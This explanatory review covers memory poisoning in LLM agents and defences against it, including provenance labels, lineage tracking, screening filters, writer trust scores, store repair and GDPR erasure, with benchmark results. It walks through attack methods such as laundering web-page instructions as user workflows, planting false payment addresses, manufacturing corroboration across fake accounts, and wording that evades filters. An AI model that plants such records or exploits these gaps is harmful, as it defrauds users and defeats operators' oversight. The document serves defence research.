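Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In their example, a web page contains an instruction for the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The model that summarizes the session saves this as the user's own workflow. The saved record contains no suspicious command for a filter to find, and it seems to have the user's authority.

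Memories misstated where their content came from even when they did little immediate harm. In tasks based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use banking, travel and workplace tools, memories written by a small Qwen model led to the attacker's action in only 8.3% of cases. But 99.0% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. An operator who measured only successful attacks would wrongly conclude that the store was fairly clean.

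Their remedy, a program called PPMF, keeps the source in separate fields that the summarising model can't edit. Its six levels of trust, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Each claim in a summary gets the level of its least trusted supporting source, as in Biba's rule. A claim can rise only if the platform has recorded an approval from the same user for the same target and kind of action. "Trusted tool" means only that the tool is genuine, so if the luggage shop's parcel tracker fetches a web page, what it returns is still external.

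Before the agent uses a tool, PPMF finds the memories that support the action and compares their trust level with the action's risk. External records are enough for lookups. Navigation needs at least user history, while purchases, credential changes and other actions that affect the outside world need a recorded confirmation. If several memories might be the source of an account number, PPMF uses the trust level of the least trusted one, so an unrelated confirmed record can't raise the trust level of an attacker's account number.

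Xu and colleagues compared PPMF with other defences on 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions that the user had confirmed, then on a second set of the same size whose attacks were better disguised. The table gives results for memories written by Qwen2.5-14B.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed, disguised set |
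|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Content filter | 20.0% | 50% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Action check without reliable provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPMF | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The content filter worked moderately well until the wording changed, and then it had no effect. PPMF's perfect scores are less informative because they follow almost directly from the design of the test. PPMF checks for a recorded confirmation, which every legitimate action had and every attack lacked. The same applies to a larger test with 3,680 web pages, where PPMF again made no mistakes while two text filters let through 61% and 69% of attacks.

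The tests with damaged labels are more useful to an operator because they show that the protection is about as reliable as the labels. When 20% of the provenance was missing, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they wrongly lowered the risk rating of 10% of the actions, 11.2% did.

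Legitimate actions can also fail because the software doesn't retrieve their confirmation. With 20 irrelevant memories added to each task, the agent completed 79.4% of confirmed actions when it retrieved ten memories and 99.0% when it retrieved twenty.

Confirmations also take people's time, and the study didn't measure how users respond to frequent requests. If one in ten of the support firm's 10,000 daily tasks needed a new confirmation, people would have to approve 1,000 actions a day, and many would probably stop reading the requests. The study also leaves open whose confirmation counts when many tenants share a store. A luggage-shop customer can approve a change to his own account, but his approval shouldn't make a record trustworthy for hotel guests.

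PPMF also checks only the agent's tool use. An instance that types the fraudster's address into a chat reply may not use a tool, so the operator would have to treat links in replies as actions too.

### Following influence through several rewrites

Some attackers get the agent to write the harmful record for them. Ouyang and Hou describe an attacker who plants pieces of a false conclusion in several documents and waits for the agent to combine them. The support agent might read in one document that card pages sometimes move, and find the fraudster's site listed among payment pages in another.

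MemLineage logs which memories the agent had retrieved when it wrote each new one, and weights each link by how much the old memory influenced the new one. If a chain of links leads back to an external source and every link's weight is at or above a threshold, the new memory counts as untrusted. The agent can still read it, but the software blocks sensitive actions that depend on it. In some cases, the software can instead replace the attacker's value with one from a trusted memory, such as the official payment address, and allow the action.

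Choosing the threshold is difficult because measured influence may weaken with each rewrite. Ouyang and Hou model a case in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one has 70% of the weight before it:

weight of link *K* = 0.9 × 0.7^(*K* − 1)

The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.216. A threshold of 0.30 looked safe when Ouyang and Hou tested one rewrite, but it would miss this link, so they recommend 0.10 or lower for chains of five. A lower threshold marks more harmless records as untrusted, because agents often have external content in their context when they write. An attacker might respond by spreading a claim over many documents, each with too little influence to cross the threshold. Ouyang and Hou leave attackers who probe the system this way to future work.

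The researchers also connected MemLineage to a real model on six banking tasks from AgentDojo. Only one of the six attacks succeeded with no defence, so they deliberately made the tools vulnerable. All six attacks then succeeded with no defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded against MemLineage. With only six attempts, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%.

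The signing, logging and checking take less than a millisecond per operation, far less than a model takes to reply. Estimating influence can take longer, since one of the three proposed methods uses a second model to judge it. Another method needs access to the first model's internal attention values, which firms that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

### Trust limits among several agents

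PPMF and MemLineage deal mainly with provenance for a single agent. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines provenance with permissions and tests teams of four agents that share a memory. An agent can read a derived record only if it is allowed to read all of that record's sources. The software first removes the records an agent may not read, then ranks the rest by similarity multiplied by trust.

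The software multiplies several factors to get a record's trust score, so problems in the record's ancestry compound. An untrusted or poisoned ancestor multiplies the score by 0.25, and a private one by 0.45. A record that would otherwise score 0.8 falls to 0.2 with a poisoned ancestor, and to 0.09 if it also has a private one. When an agent proposes an action, the software checks the supporting records again. It requires a score of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one, so a record with a poisoned ancestor would score too low to support even an answer.

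The benchmark had 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software engineering and research, all run with a small Qwen model. In each task, the right decision was either to allow the proposed action, block it, ask for verification or remove part of the content. The "safe outcomes" in the table include any intervention made when allowing the action would have been wrong, even if a different intervention was the right one.

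| Method | Safe outcomes | Exactly right decisions | Harmless tasks allowed | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shared store | 67.3% | 40.9% | 88.8% | 28.4% |
| Simplified MemLineage | 74.4% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 21.2% |
| Each record's own labels, without ancestry | 74.7% | 46.4% | 88.0% | 20.8% |
| MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 72.7% | 90.2% | 1.5% |
| MAP-Graph without its permission filter | 96.0% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 0.04% |

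The most relevant comparison is with the method that used only each record's own labels. It had the same kinds of information about owners, trust and risk as MAP-Graph but didn't check a record's ancestors, and it allowed about 14 times as many unsafe actions. MAP-Graph didn't achieve its safety in this test by refusing harmless work, although it often chose the wrong kind of intervention.

The last row shows why such systems should not be evaluated on task results alone. Without the permission filter, almost every measure of performance improved because agents had more information, but every attempt they made to read a forbidden record also succeeded.

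MAP-Graph allowed unsafe actions in 41 (9.1%) of the 450 tasks designed to test high-risk actions. It allowed none elsewhere in the benchmark, so the final check before an action is its weakest part. The results come from a single run, and the tasks supplied correct labels for trust, ownership and risk. A real operator has to produce those labels, and Xu and colleagues' results show what happens when some are wrong. On a subset of 540 tasks with another model, GLM-4-9B, MAP-Graph had slightly fewer safe outcomes than the method without ancestry (86.3% against 88.9%), though it allowed fewer unsafe actions.

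Recording ancestry takes some storage. The graph for an average task had about 40 items and 247 links. A reduced version with 25 items and 71 links performed almost as well. Wang and colleagues cleared the graph after every task, so these figures don't show how large it would grow in a store that lasts for years.

### Screening the text

An operator can't use labels to detect a false statement from a trusted source or to decide which untrusted records deserve endorsement. Both tasks require a person or a program to check the content. Developers already have filters against prompt injection, which they may hope will also catch memory poisoning.

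Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on MPBench, then adapted three of them to memory attacks.

| Filter | Attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks detected after adaptation | Harmless inputs flagged after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 47.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | not tested | not tested |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 61.0% | 8.7% |
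| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 61.6% | 2.7% |

Even PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its guard, missed about a third of the attacks. It found 84% of those with recognisable commands or similar warning signs, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past successes or procedures. Dash and colleagues conclude that adapting the filters doesn't meaningfully improve detection and that the weakness is structural. Although no filter came close to catching every attack, their conclusion slightly understates the improvement in CommandSans, whose false alarms fell from 45% to under 9% while it caught more attacks.

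A filter like PromptArmor can still help choose which records a person reviews. Suppose the support firm's instances propose 1,000 records a day, and one of them is malicious. At the rates in the table, PromptArmor would flag about ten harmless records a day, few enough for a reviewer to check easily, and would catch the malicious one two times in three. DataFilter would flag more than 500 records a day and usually miss the malicious one. The firm would have to measure these rates on its own records.

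Torres and colleagues found an even larger effect of wording. They asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection in the emails they had used to attack office assistants. It detected 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely stated a false fact.

They therefore built a defence specifically for memory, AM-Sentry, with three admission policies and an optional screen that reviews records again at retrieval. The most lenient policy asks a model whether a record will be useful. The middle one has the model score the record's origin (*o*), trustworthiness (*r*), type (*t*) and usefulness (*u*) from 0 to 1, and admits it if both of these conditions hold:

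0.6*u* + 0.4*r* > 0.4

*t* × (1 − *o*) < 0.6

The second condition is meant to exclude dangerous records, but it is too permissive to stop one of the attacks in the same study. Contact information has a type score of 0.1, so the product can never exceed 0.1, even for an unknown sender, and a false change of address always passes as harmless. An outright instruction from a client scores 1.0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and also passes. This is consistent with the results for Gemini, where the policy still admitted 70% to 84% of the false messages.

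Under the strictest policy, a model checks each record against a seven-item list, which includes whether the record could change the agent's behaviour or contradicts other memories. A second model then looks for signs that the attacker's text has manipulated the first. With the three stronger models, the policy reduced the share of false messages admitted from nearly all to 15% on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, the policy still admitted 77%, apparently because the small model couldn't apply the checklist properly.

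Without a defence, about 60% of attacks across all models ended in harm. Adding the retrieval screen cut that share to below 12% for the stronger models and to 20% for Llama. On one memory system, A-Mem, answer quality fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most models. The trade-off seems good, but Torres and colleagues measured it on one simulated working week of their own design. They do not report how many useful records the policy rejected, and a rare lesson could disappear without affecting the answer-quality score. The strictest policy also needs up to two model calls for every record, plus more at retrieval.

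The attackers in this test didn't know about AM-Sentry. *MemoryDojo* showed that practising against a target can help an attacker considerably, so the 12% applies to attackers who haven't tried to get past the checklist. The disguised attacks in Xu and colleagues' study were also fixed in advance and not tuned against PPMF. None of these results shows how the defences would perform against a patient attacker with a copy of the software.

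An operator can also reduce the influence of untrusted sources without excluding them, but this has a similar drawback. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Karunanidhi in which plain false assertions got past content screening. Penalizing untrusted sources more heavily in the ranking could restore accuracy, but it could also push out true evidence from the same kinds of source. At the support firm, for example, it could push out reports from customers, who are often the first to notice that an error code's meaning has changed.

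### Trust scores for writers

The firm could look at a writer's record as well as at what it writes. OWASP includes memory and context poisoning, under the code ASI06, among its ten critical threats to AI agents. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, responds to that entry with a trust score for each agent that writes to a common store:

trust = α / (α + β)

Here α represents evidence of good behaviour and β evidence of bad behaviour, such as contradictory writes or a sudden burst of writes. In the tests, a new agent started with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a score of 0.667. The software blocks writes from agents that score below 0.3. It needs no model calls, so it uses much less compute than AM-Sentry.

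In Bhardwaj's simulation of nine honest agents and one that wrote false records throughout, the honest agents ended with a score of 0.946 and the attacker with 0.048. The score of a "sleeper" agent, which behaved well for 100 operations and then maliciously for 100 more, fell from 0.902 to 0.249. Bhardwaj does not report how many false records other agents retrieved or acted on.

The sleeper result is less reassuring on a closer look. If every false write reduced the score by the same rule, the score after *k* of them would be about

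0.902 / (1 + 0.0262*k*)

The score falls below 0.3 only after 77 false writes, but the fraudster needs just one. A single record that contradicts nothing and arrives at a normal time may not lower the score. An attacker whose score falls can open a new account and start again at 0.667.

Scoring the writers would also judge the wrong party at the support firm, because instance 212 may have an excellent history and still save what a dishonest customer told it. The score should belong to the source of the information, but a source's good record mainly shows that an attack through it would now achieve more. Trust scores seem better suited to finding a faulty agent that produces many bad records than to stopping someone who carefully plants one.

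### When agreement is misleading

Another approach compares records with one another. Lin and colleagues describe A-MemGuard, which retrieves several related memories, works through the problem separately with each, and treats disagreement between the results as a sign of an attack. If four records about R-31 send customers to the official payment page and a fifth sends them elsewhere, the fifth is suspect. A-MemGuard also saves the attacks it detects as lessons for later.

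Torres and colleagues object that this doesn't work for memories of plain facts. A stored email address has no chain of reasoning to compare with another. The method may suit past cases and procedures better, since software can follow and compare their steps.

More generally, the majority of records can be wrong. If an attacker has written three of the five retrieved records, the two accurate ones look anomalous, and the software might then save a lesson that warns against accurate information. Even without an attacker, when the payment company changes the meaning of R-31 in June, the first correct record will contradict every older one. Records copied from one another will also agree even if the original was wrong.

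Suppose the firm admits a payment address once three different customers have mentioned it. The fraudster opens six accounts and tells the same story from each, and each attempt has a 60% chance of producing a record. The probability that at least three succeed is

1 − (0.4⁶ + 6 × 0.6 × 0.4⁵ + 15 × 0.6² × 0.4⁴) = 0.82

Requiring confirmations from more customers only makes an attacker open more accounts. The requirement would help much more if the confirmations had to come from sources he can't easily create, such as the payment company's own server or long-standing customers of different tenants.

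Lin and colleagues report that a 2026 design by Louck, TMA-NM, deals with this "manufactured corroboration". A record's authority depends on its authenticated origins and on explicit endorsement, so repetition adds none. Louck checked the rule in a limited formal model and with a mathematical argument. Both assume that the software labels origins correctly, so someone would still need to work out that six accounts belong to one fraudster.

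### Releasing a record gradually

After the tests, the firm must decide who gets the record first. Sharing it more widely should be a new decision, since evidence that satisfied one tenant may not satisfy another. Lin and colleagues describe two designs that work this way. MAPLE-Guard checks a record when an agent first writes it and again when it moves from private to shared memory. In Zep Agent Skills, a procedure can include the history of the runs that produced it, but the receiving system accepts or rejects the procedure for its own users.

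A trial with a few instances limits the damage from a false record but may not reveal the error. With the earlier figures, the false R-31 record affects 50 tasks a day across 500 instances, so it would affect about one a day in a trial with ten. Over a week, about seven customers would get the wrong address instead of 350. If only 2% of affected tasks lead to a report, the chance of any complaint that week is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%, so a week without complaints would be weak evidence that the records are correct.

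The firm therefore needs to check the trial's outcomes itself. It could ask the payment company whether each customer registered a new card, which would expose a website that only collects card numbers. A more careful fraudster would get past this check by forwarding the details to the real payment page so that the refund went through. For a few dangerous values, such as payment addresses and bank accounts, it is safer to keep a fixed list of approved values and have the software reject any others, whatever the shared store contains. Instances can still learn from one another that R-31 calls for a new card, but no customer's message can change where the card details go.

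## Removing false or private records after the fact

Suppose the fraudster's record gets past every check, and customers start complaining that support agents send them to a strange website. The support firm's engineers would probably blame the model. But giving it stricter instructions, retraining it or switching to another supplier's model wouldn't remove the record from the store, and the agents would still read it.

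### Telling a bad record from a bad model

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose three reporting agents put customer numbers in reports to the board, against its privacy rules. The company retrains the model, but the numbers soon reappear because the agents' shared store contains a document, uploaded months earlier, that looks like a compliance policy requiring them.

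The researchers built such a system and tested 70 false policies in it, 50 for finance and 20 for health records. In 65 cases, the policy made agents disclose forbidden identifiers more often. In the other five, agents disclosed them even without the policy. In 59 of the 65, the agent cited the false policy as its authority in its reasoning.

They then gave 64 cases to three existing methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure from its logs. One attributed every failure to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified the memory's role as ambiguous in all 64. The abstract mentions only the result of 64 out of 64. Because the memory was at fault in every case, a method that always attributed failures to the model would have scored the same, so the test can't show how well any of the methods separates the two causes.

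The abstract also overstates how well the false policies evaded detection. It reports that four safety classifiers detected nothing, but only AprielGuard and Granite Guardian missed everything. Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports. WildGuard flagged 30% of them, and 14% of the false policies as they entered the store. A firm that ran all four would have had some warning, though mostly after an agent had written the report.

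Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model alone can tell a poisoned store from a faulty model. The proof assumes that the auditor can't distinguish the false policy from harmless text. It doesn't apply to an auditor who can change the store and rerun the task, as their diagnostic method does. The method reproduces the fault, then removes one record at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often. It treats the first record whose removal ends the fault as the cause.

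This method identified the false policy in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios where the fault could be reproduced, and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the experiment over six rounds and reported the first round that met all their targets. Two earlier rounds had each produced a false alarm. In the three misses, one model kept producing patient identifiers after the policy was removed, apparently because it was imitating earlier outputs saved in the store.

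Removing one record at a time also fails when several records can each cause the fault. If other records repeat the fraudster's address, the fault persists after the original is removed, so the original is wrongly ruled out as a cause. The firm should therefore use its provenance records to group related entries and remove each group together.

### Three ways to repair the store

Suppose the engineers find the false R-31 record. By then, instances have written 12 records derived from it, including a summary of refund advice and a script containing the fraudster's address. They have also written 300 valid records that don't depend on it.

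| Repair | The 12 derived records | The 300 sound records | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the snapshot from just before the false record | Gone | Lost | The date of the false write and a snapshot from before it |
| Delete only the false record | All remain | Kept | The false record's identifier |
| Delete the false record and everything derived from it | Gone, if the provenance is complete | Kept | A complete list of which records came from which |

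*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for the first kind of repair. The system saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write and marks one version as active. Rolling back makes an earlier version active, and all later reads use only that version. A user can describe the change to undo in ordinary language, and the system searches short descriptions of the versions to find the right one.

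Fast restoration takes a lot of storage. If the software saved every snapshot in full, 10,000 writes would produce about 50 million copies of records. ChronoMem rolls back only one user's memory in one application. In a store shared by 40 tenants, undoing the luggage shop's mistake this way would also delete the hotel chain's recent lessons. No rollback can recover card details that customers have already entered on the fraudster's website, so the firm would still have to contact them.

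Deleting only the false record is quick but may achieve very little. If each of the 13 bad records misleads the same number of customers, deleting one removes about 8% of the harm.

To delete the derived records too, the software follows the links from the false record to every record that used it, then to every record that used those, until it finds no more. If the provenance is missing links to two of the 12 derived records, those two stay in the store and can lead to more false records. Some derived records may also contain sound material, so a summary that combined the false record with 30 genuine cases is worth rewriting from the genuine ones. Lin and colleagues describe a similar 2026 method that keeps whatever has independent support and recomputes only the affected steps. It improved the immediate recovery and took less computation, but some faults came back.

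The firm can combine repairs. With the earlier figures, the false record wastes an hour on each of 50 tasks a day, or 50 hours a day, not counting stolen money. If each of the 300 sound records saves five minutes once a day, losing them adds 25 hours of work a day. Restoring the snapshot at once is therefore better than leaving the store as it is while engineers trace the derived records. The engineers can keep the 300 sound records in quarantine and put each one back once they have checked it.

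### Why derived records keep the fault

There is little research on this kind of recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that the works paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to recovering from errors or discarding information. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing derived records. They point out that proof of recovery has to cover every place where the harmful influence might return, while a single successful attack is enough to prove a system vulnerable.

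*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting the source can achieve little. In its experiment, a single agent worked through difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 over five rounds. After each round, a model distilled the agent's work into short written skills, and the software put all of them into the agent's context for the next round. The success rate rose until the third round and then fell, ending only 2 points above the first round.

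Lin and colleagues report that removing the skills they had identified as harmful recovered only 17% of the agent's lost performance. Also removing all the descendants of those skills recovered more, but not all of it. The harm probably spread because the model had the earlier skills in its context when it wrote each new one. For example, if an early skill recommends skipping a test to save time, a later one may build on that shortcut without mentioning its source.

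Shang and colleagues call this contamination irreversible, which is too strong, because removing the descendants helped. But that can mean deleting many skills, since they count as a descendant any skill the model wrote while the harmful one was in its context. If every skill goes into every context, all later skills are descendants, and deleting them amounts to restoring a snapshot from before the harmful one was added. An agent that retrieves only a few records at a time has fewer descendants to delete.

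The 17% also warrants caution because the benchmark was split into sets of 50, 14 and 25 tasks, so one or two tasks could account for a difference of a few points. The evidence for checking skills before admitting them is somewhat stronger. With these checks, performance improved in every round and reached 72%, 10 points above the best round without them.

### Weakening suspicious records instead of deleting them

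When the firm can't tell exactly which records are bad, it could make suspicious ones harder to retrieve. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called DREAM. Every record has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the software ranks records by *w* multiplied by their similarity to the query.

At intervals, DREAM adds a little random noise to each record's embedding and scores how stable the record seems. Records that score well below the average become suspect. If a record is suspect or hasn't proved useful, each round multiplies its weight by e^(−λ), where

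λ = λ₀ × (1 + *k* × *s*) × (1 − *c*)

Here *s* is the suspicion built up against the record, *c* is its past usefulness, and λ₀ and *k* are settings. If λ₀ is 0.1 and *k* is 4, a fully suspect record that has never been useful falls to 0.7% of its starting weight after ten rounds. Stable and useful records instead move back towards full weight.

Liu and colleagues report that DREAM cut the success of trigger-based attacks by more than 95% on an agent that answers questions about health records. It also ran up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard, the method that compares related memories. For MINJA-style attacks, they claim only that DREAM is competitive with other defences.

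DREAM assumes that only a small fraction of records are malicious. That seems reasonable for 13 bad records among thousands, but like A-MemGuard, DREAM can fail when most of the records on a subject are false. Its score also doesn't measure whether a record is true. If all embeddings have the same length, noise shifts them by about the same amount, so the score depends mostly on how close a record is to the average of the whole store.

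The formula also lowers the weight of some sound records. In the example above, a rarely used lesson with no suspicion against it still falls to 37% of its weight after ten rounds. But the fraudster's record may look useful if he forwards the card details so that refunds go through. With a usefulness of 0.9, it would keep 61% of its weight even under full suspicion. Lowering a weight is easy to reverse, so it is a sensible temporary measure, but a private record with a low weight is still in the store.

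### What the right to erasure requires

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay. The right applies when, for example, the organisation no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. The organisation can refuse in some cases, such as when the law requires it to keep the data or it needs the data for a legal claim. It normally has one month to respond, and up to two more in complicated cases. It must also tell anyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

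In the running example, the luggage shop probably decides why and how to use its customers' data, so the duty to erase data falls on the shop, and the support firm has to help. If a customer asks for erasure, they have to find her name, address and refund history wherever the firm's software has copied them. They can keep the lesson that R-31 means an expired card, provided nobody can connect it to her.

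The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the UK's version of the same right, accepts that data may stay in a backup until the organisation overwrites it, but expects the organisation to put the data beyond use in the meantime. The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If the training was unlawful, authorities can order an organisation to delete the model.

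Deleting the visible record can leave copies in several places:

- **Summaries and lessons.** A model may have rewritten the customer's details in other words, so a search for her name won't find them all.
- **Indexes.** Some databases mark an entry as deleted but keep its embedding until they next rebuild the index.
- **Caches and unfinished work.** An instance may still have the details in a current plan, a working summary or cached computation.
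- **Backups and snapshots.** With a snapshot at every write, a record that existed for 300 writes is in about 300 snapshots.
- **Trained weights.** If the firm fine-tuned a model on its transcripts, there is no separate entry to delete. Retraining without her data is the surest remedy, but often an expensive one.

Deleted data can also come back. An instance could delete the customer's address today and copy it from the shop's order system tomorrow. Lin and colleagues therefore treat preventing reacquisition as a separate task from deletion. An assistant that refuses to disclose a deleted fact, as in the *GATEMEM* tests, may still have access to it.

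### Audit logs and encryption keys

A permanent audit log helps the firm find derived records, but it can also preserve the data that the customer wants erased. If the log includes the full text of every record, the firm can't erase her details without altering the log. The firm can reduce this conflict by storing the text elsewhere and logging only a hash of each record and the links between records. It can then delete the text without altering the log.

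An attacker may still be able to recover a deleted text from a plain hash of it. Suppose the attacker knows that a record contains a standard sentence followed by a phone number with nine unknown digits. There are only a billion possibilities, and an ordinary graphics card can hash them all in about a second. The software should therefore add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text. Even then, an entry showing that an agent handled a named customer's debt case is itself personal data, and the firm needs a legal reason to keep it.

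Encryption can help with copies that are hard to reach. If the software encrypts each record with its own key, deleting every copy of that key makes the record unreadable in any snapshot, backup or log that holds only the encrypted version. This doesn't affect readable copies in a context, an unencrypted index or another company's system, and it fails if a backup of the key survives. Article 17 doesn't specify whether destroying a key counts as erasure.

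LinEra, a 2026 design by Ameur and colleagues that Lin and colleagues describe, extends this to derived records. It records every source that a model could see when it wrote a summary, and deleting one of those sources makes the protected contents of the summary unreadable. The cost depends on how much the model sees at once. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns had these effects:

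| What the model summarised | Derived memories erased | Question-answering score before deletion | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |
| Whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |

The smaller figure is about what random deletion would produce. If each turn has a 1% chance of deletion, a summary of four turns has a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of losing at least one source. Longer summaries depend on more sources, so a single request destroys more of the information in the store. The software can write new summaries from the remaining sources, but these scores measure the agent's performance before it does so. A firm that expects many erasure requests should keep its summaries short and never mix different customers' data in one summary.

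### Five requirements and how to test them

Lin and colleagues combine these controls into five requirements, which they call Verifiable Memory Governance. In an appendix, they compare the published designs of two products, Mem0 and MemOS. They find that Mem0's design does not specify write authorisation or rollback, while MemOS's has features suited to the requirements. The survey and MemOS share authors, which Lin and colleagues disclose, and seven of the survey's eight authors list MemTensor, a company that builds memory systems, as an affiliation. The requirements are sensible, but an independent group might have chosen different ones.

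| Requirement | What must be true | A test for the support firm |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | Every record has an authenticated source and passed a policy check | Run known attacks such as MINJA, and count both the false records admitted and the honest ones rejected |
| Provenance visibility | An auditor can trace each record through every summary and merge to the original writes | Create records through a known chain of summaries and compare the log with that chain |
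| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only what the requester may see now | Repeat the same searches under different identities, including someone who has lost access and then regained it |
| Rollbackability | A restored store matches its earlier state, except for anything since erased or restricted | Erase a customer's record, restore an older snapshot, and check that the record doesn't return |
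| Verified forgetting | The chance of recovering erased information is no higher than a limit set in advance | Ask direct, reworded and indirect questions, and search the remaining summaries and caches |

Rolling the store back to a snapshot from before the fraudster's record would remove that record, but it would also bring back personal data that customers have since asked the firm to erase. The software therefore has to apply all later erasures and access changes to the old snapshot before any instance can read it.

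To test whether a record has been forgotten, the firm has to choose the highest chance of recovery it will accept, then ask enough questions to show that the actual chance is lower. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%, it needs 299 independent attempts with no successes, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. It should also confirm that the same questions could recover the information before deletion, because otherwise their failure afterward isn't evidence that the deletion worked. Repeating the questions with a store that never held the information shows how often the model guesses right.

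As with the access rule, an empty store would pass most of these tests, so Lin and colleagues also require the agent to reach a minimum score on tasks that need memory. This minimum is set in advance and must be higher than the agent's score with memory switched off. They propose these tests but don't report a system that passes them all. A pass would cover only the access routes and questions the firm had tried, so the firm would need to repeat the tests whenever it added a new tool or a new way to search the store.
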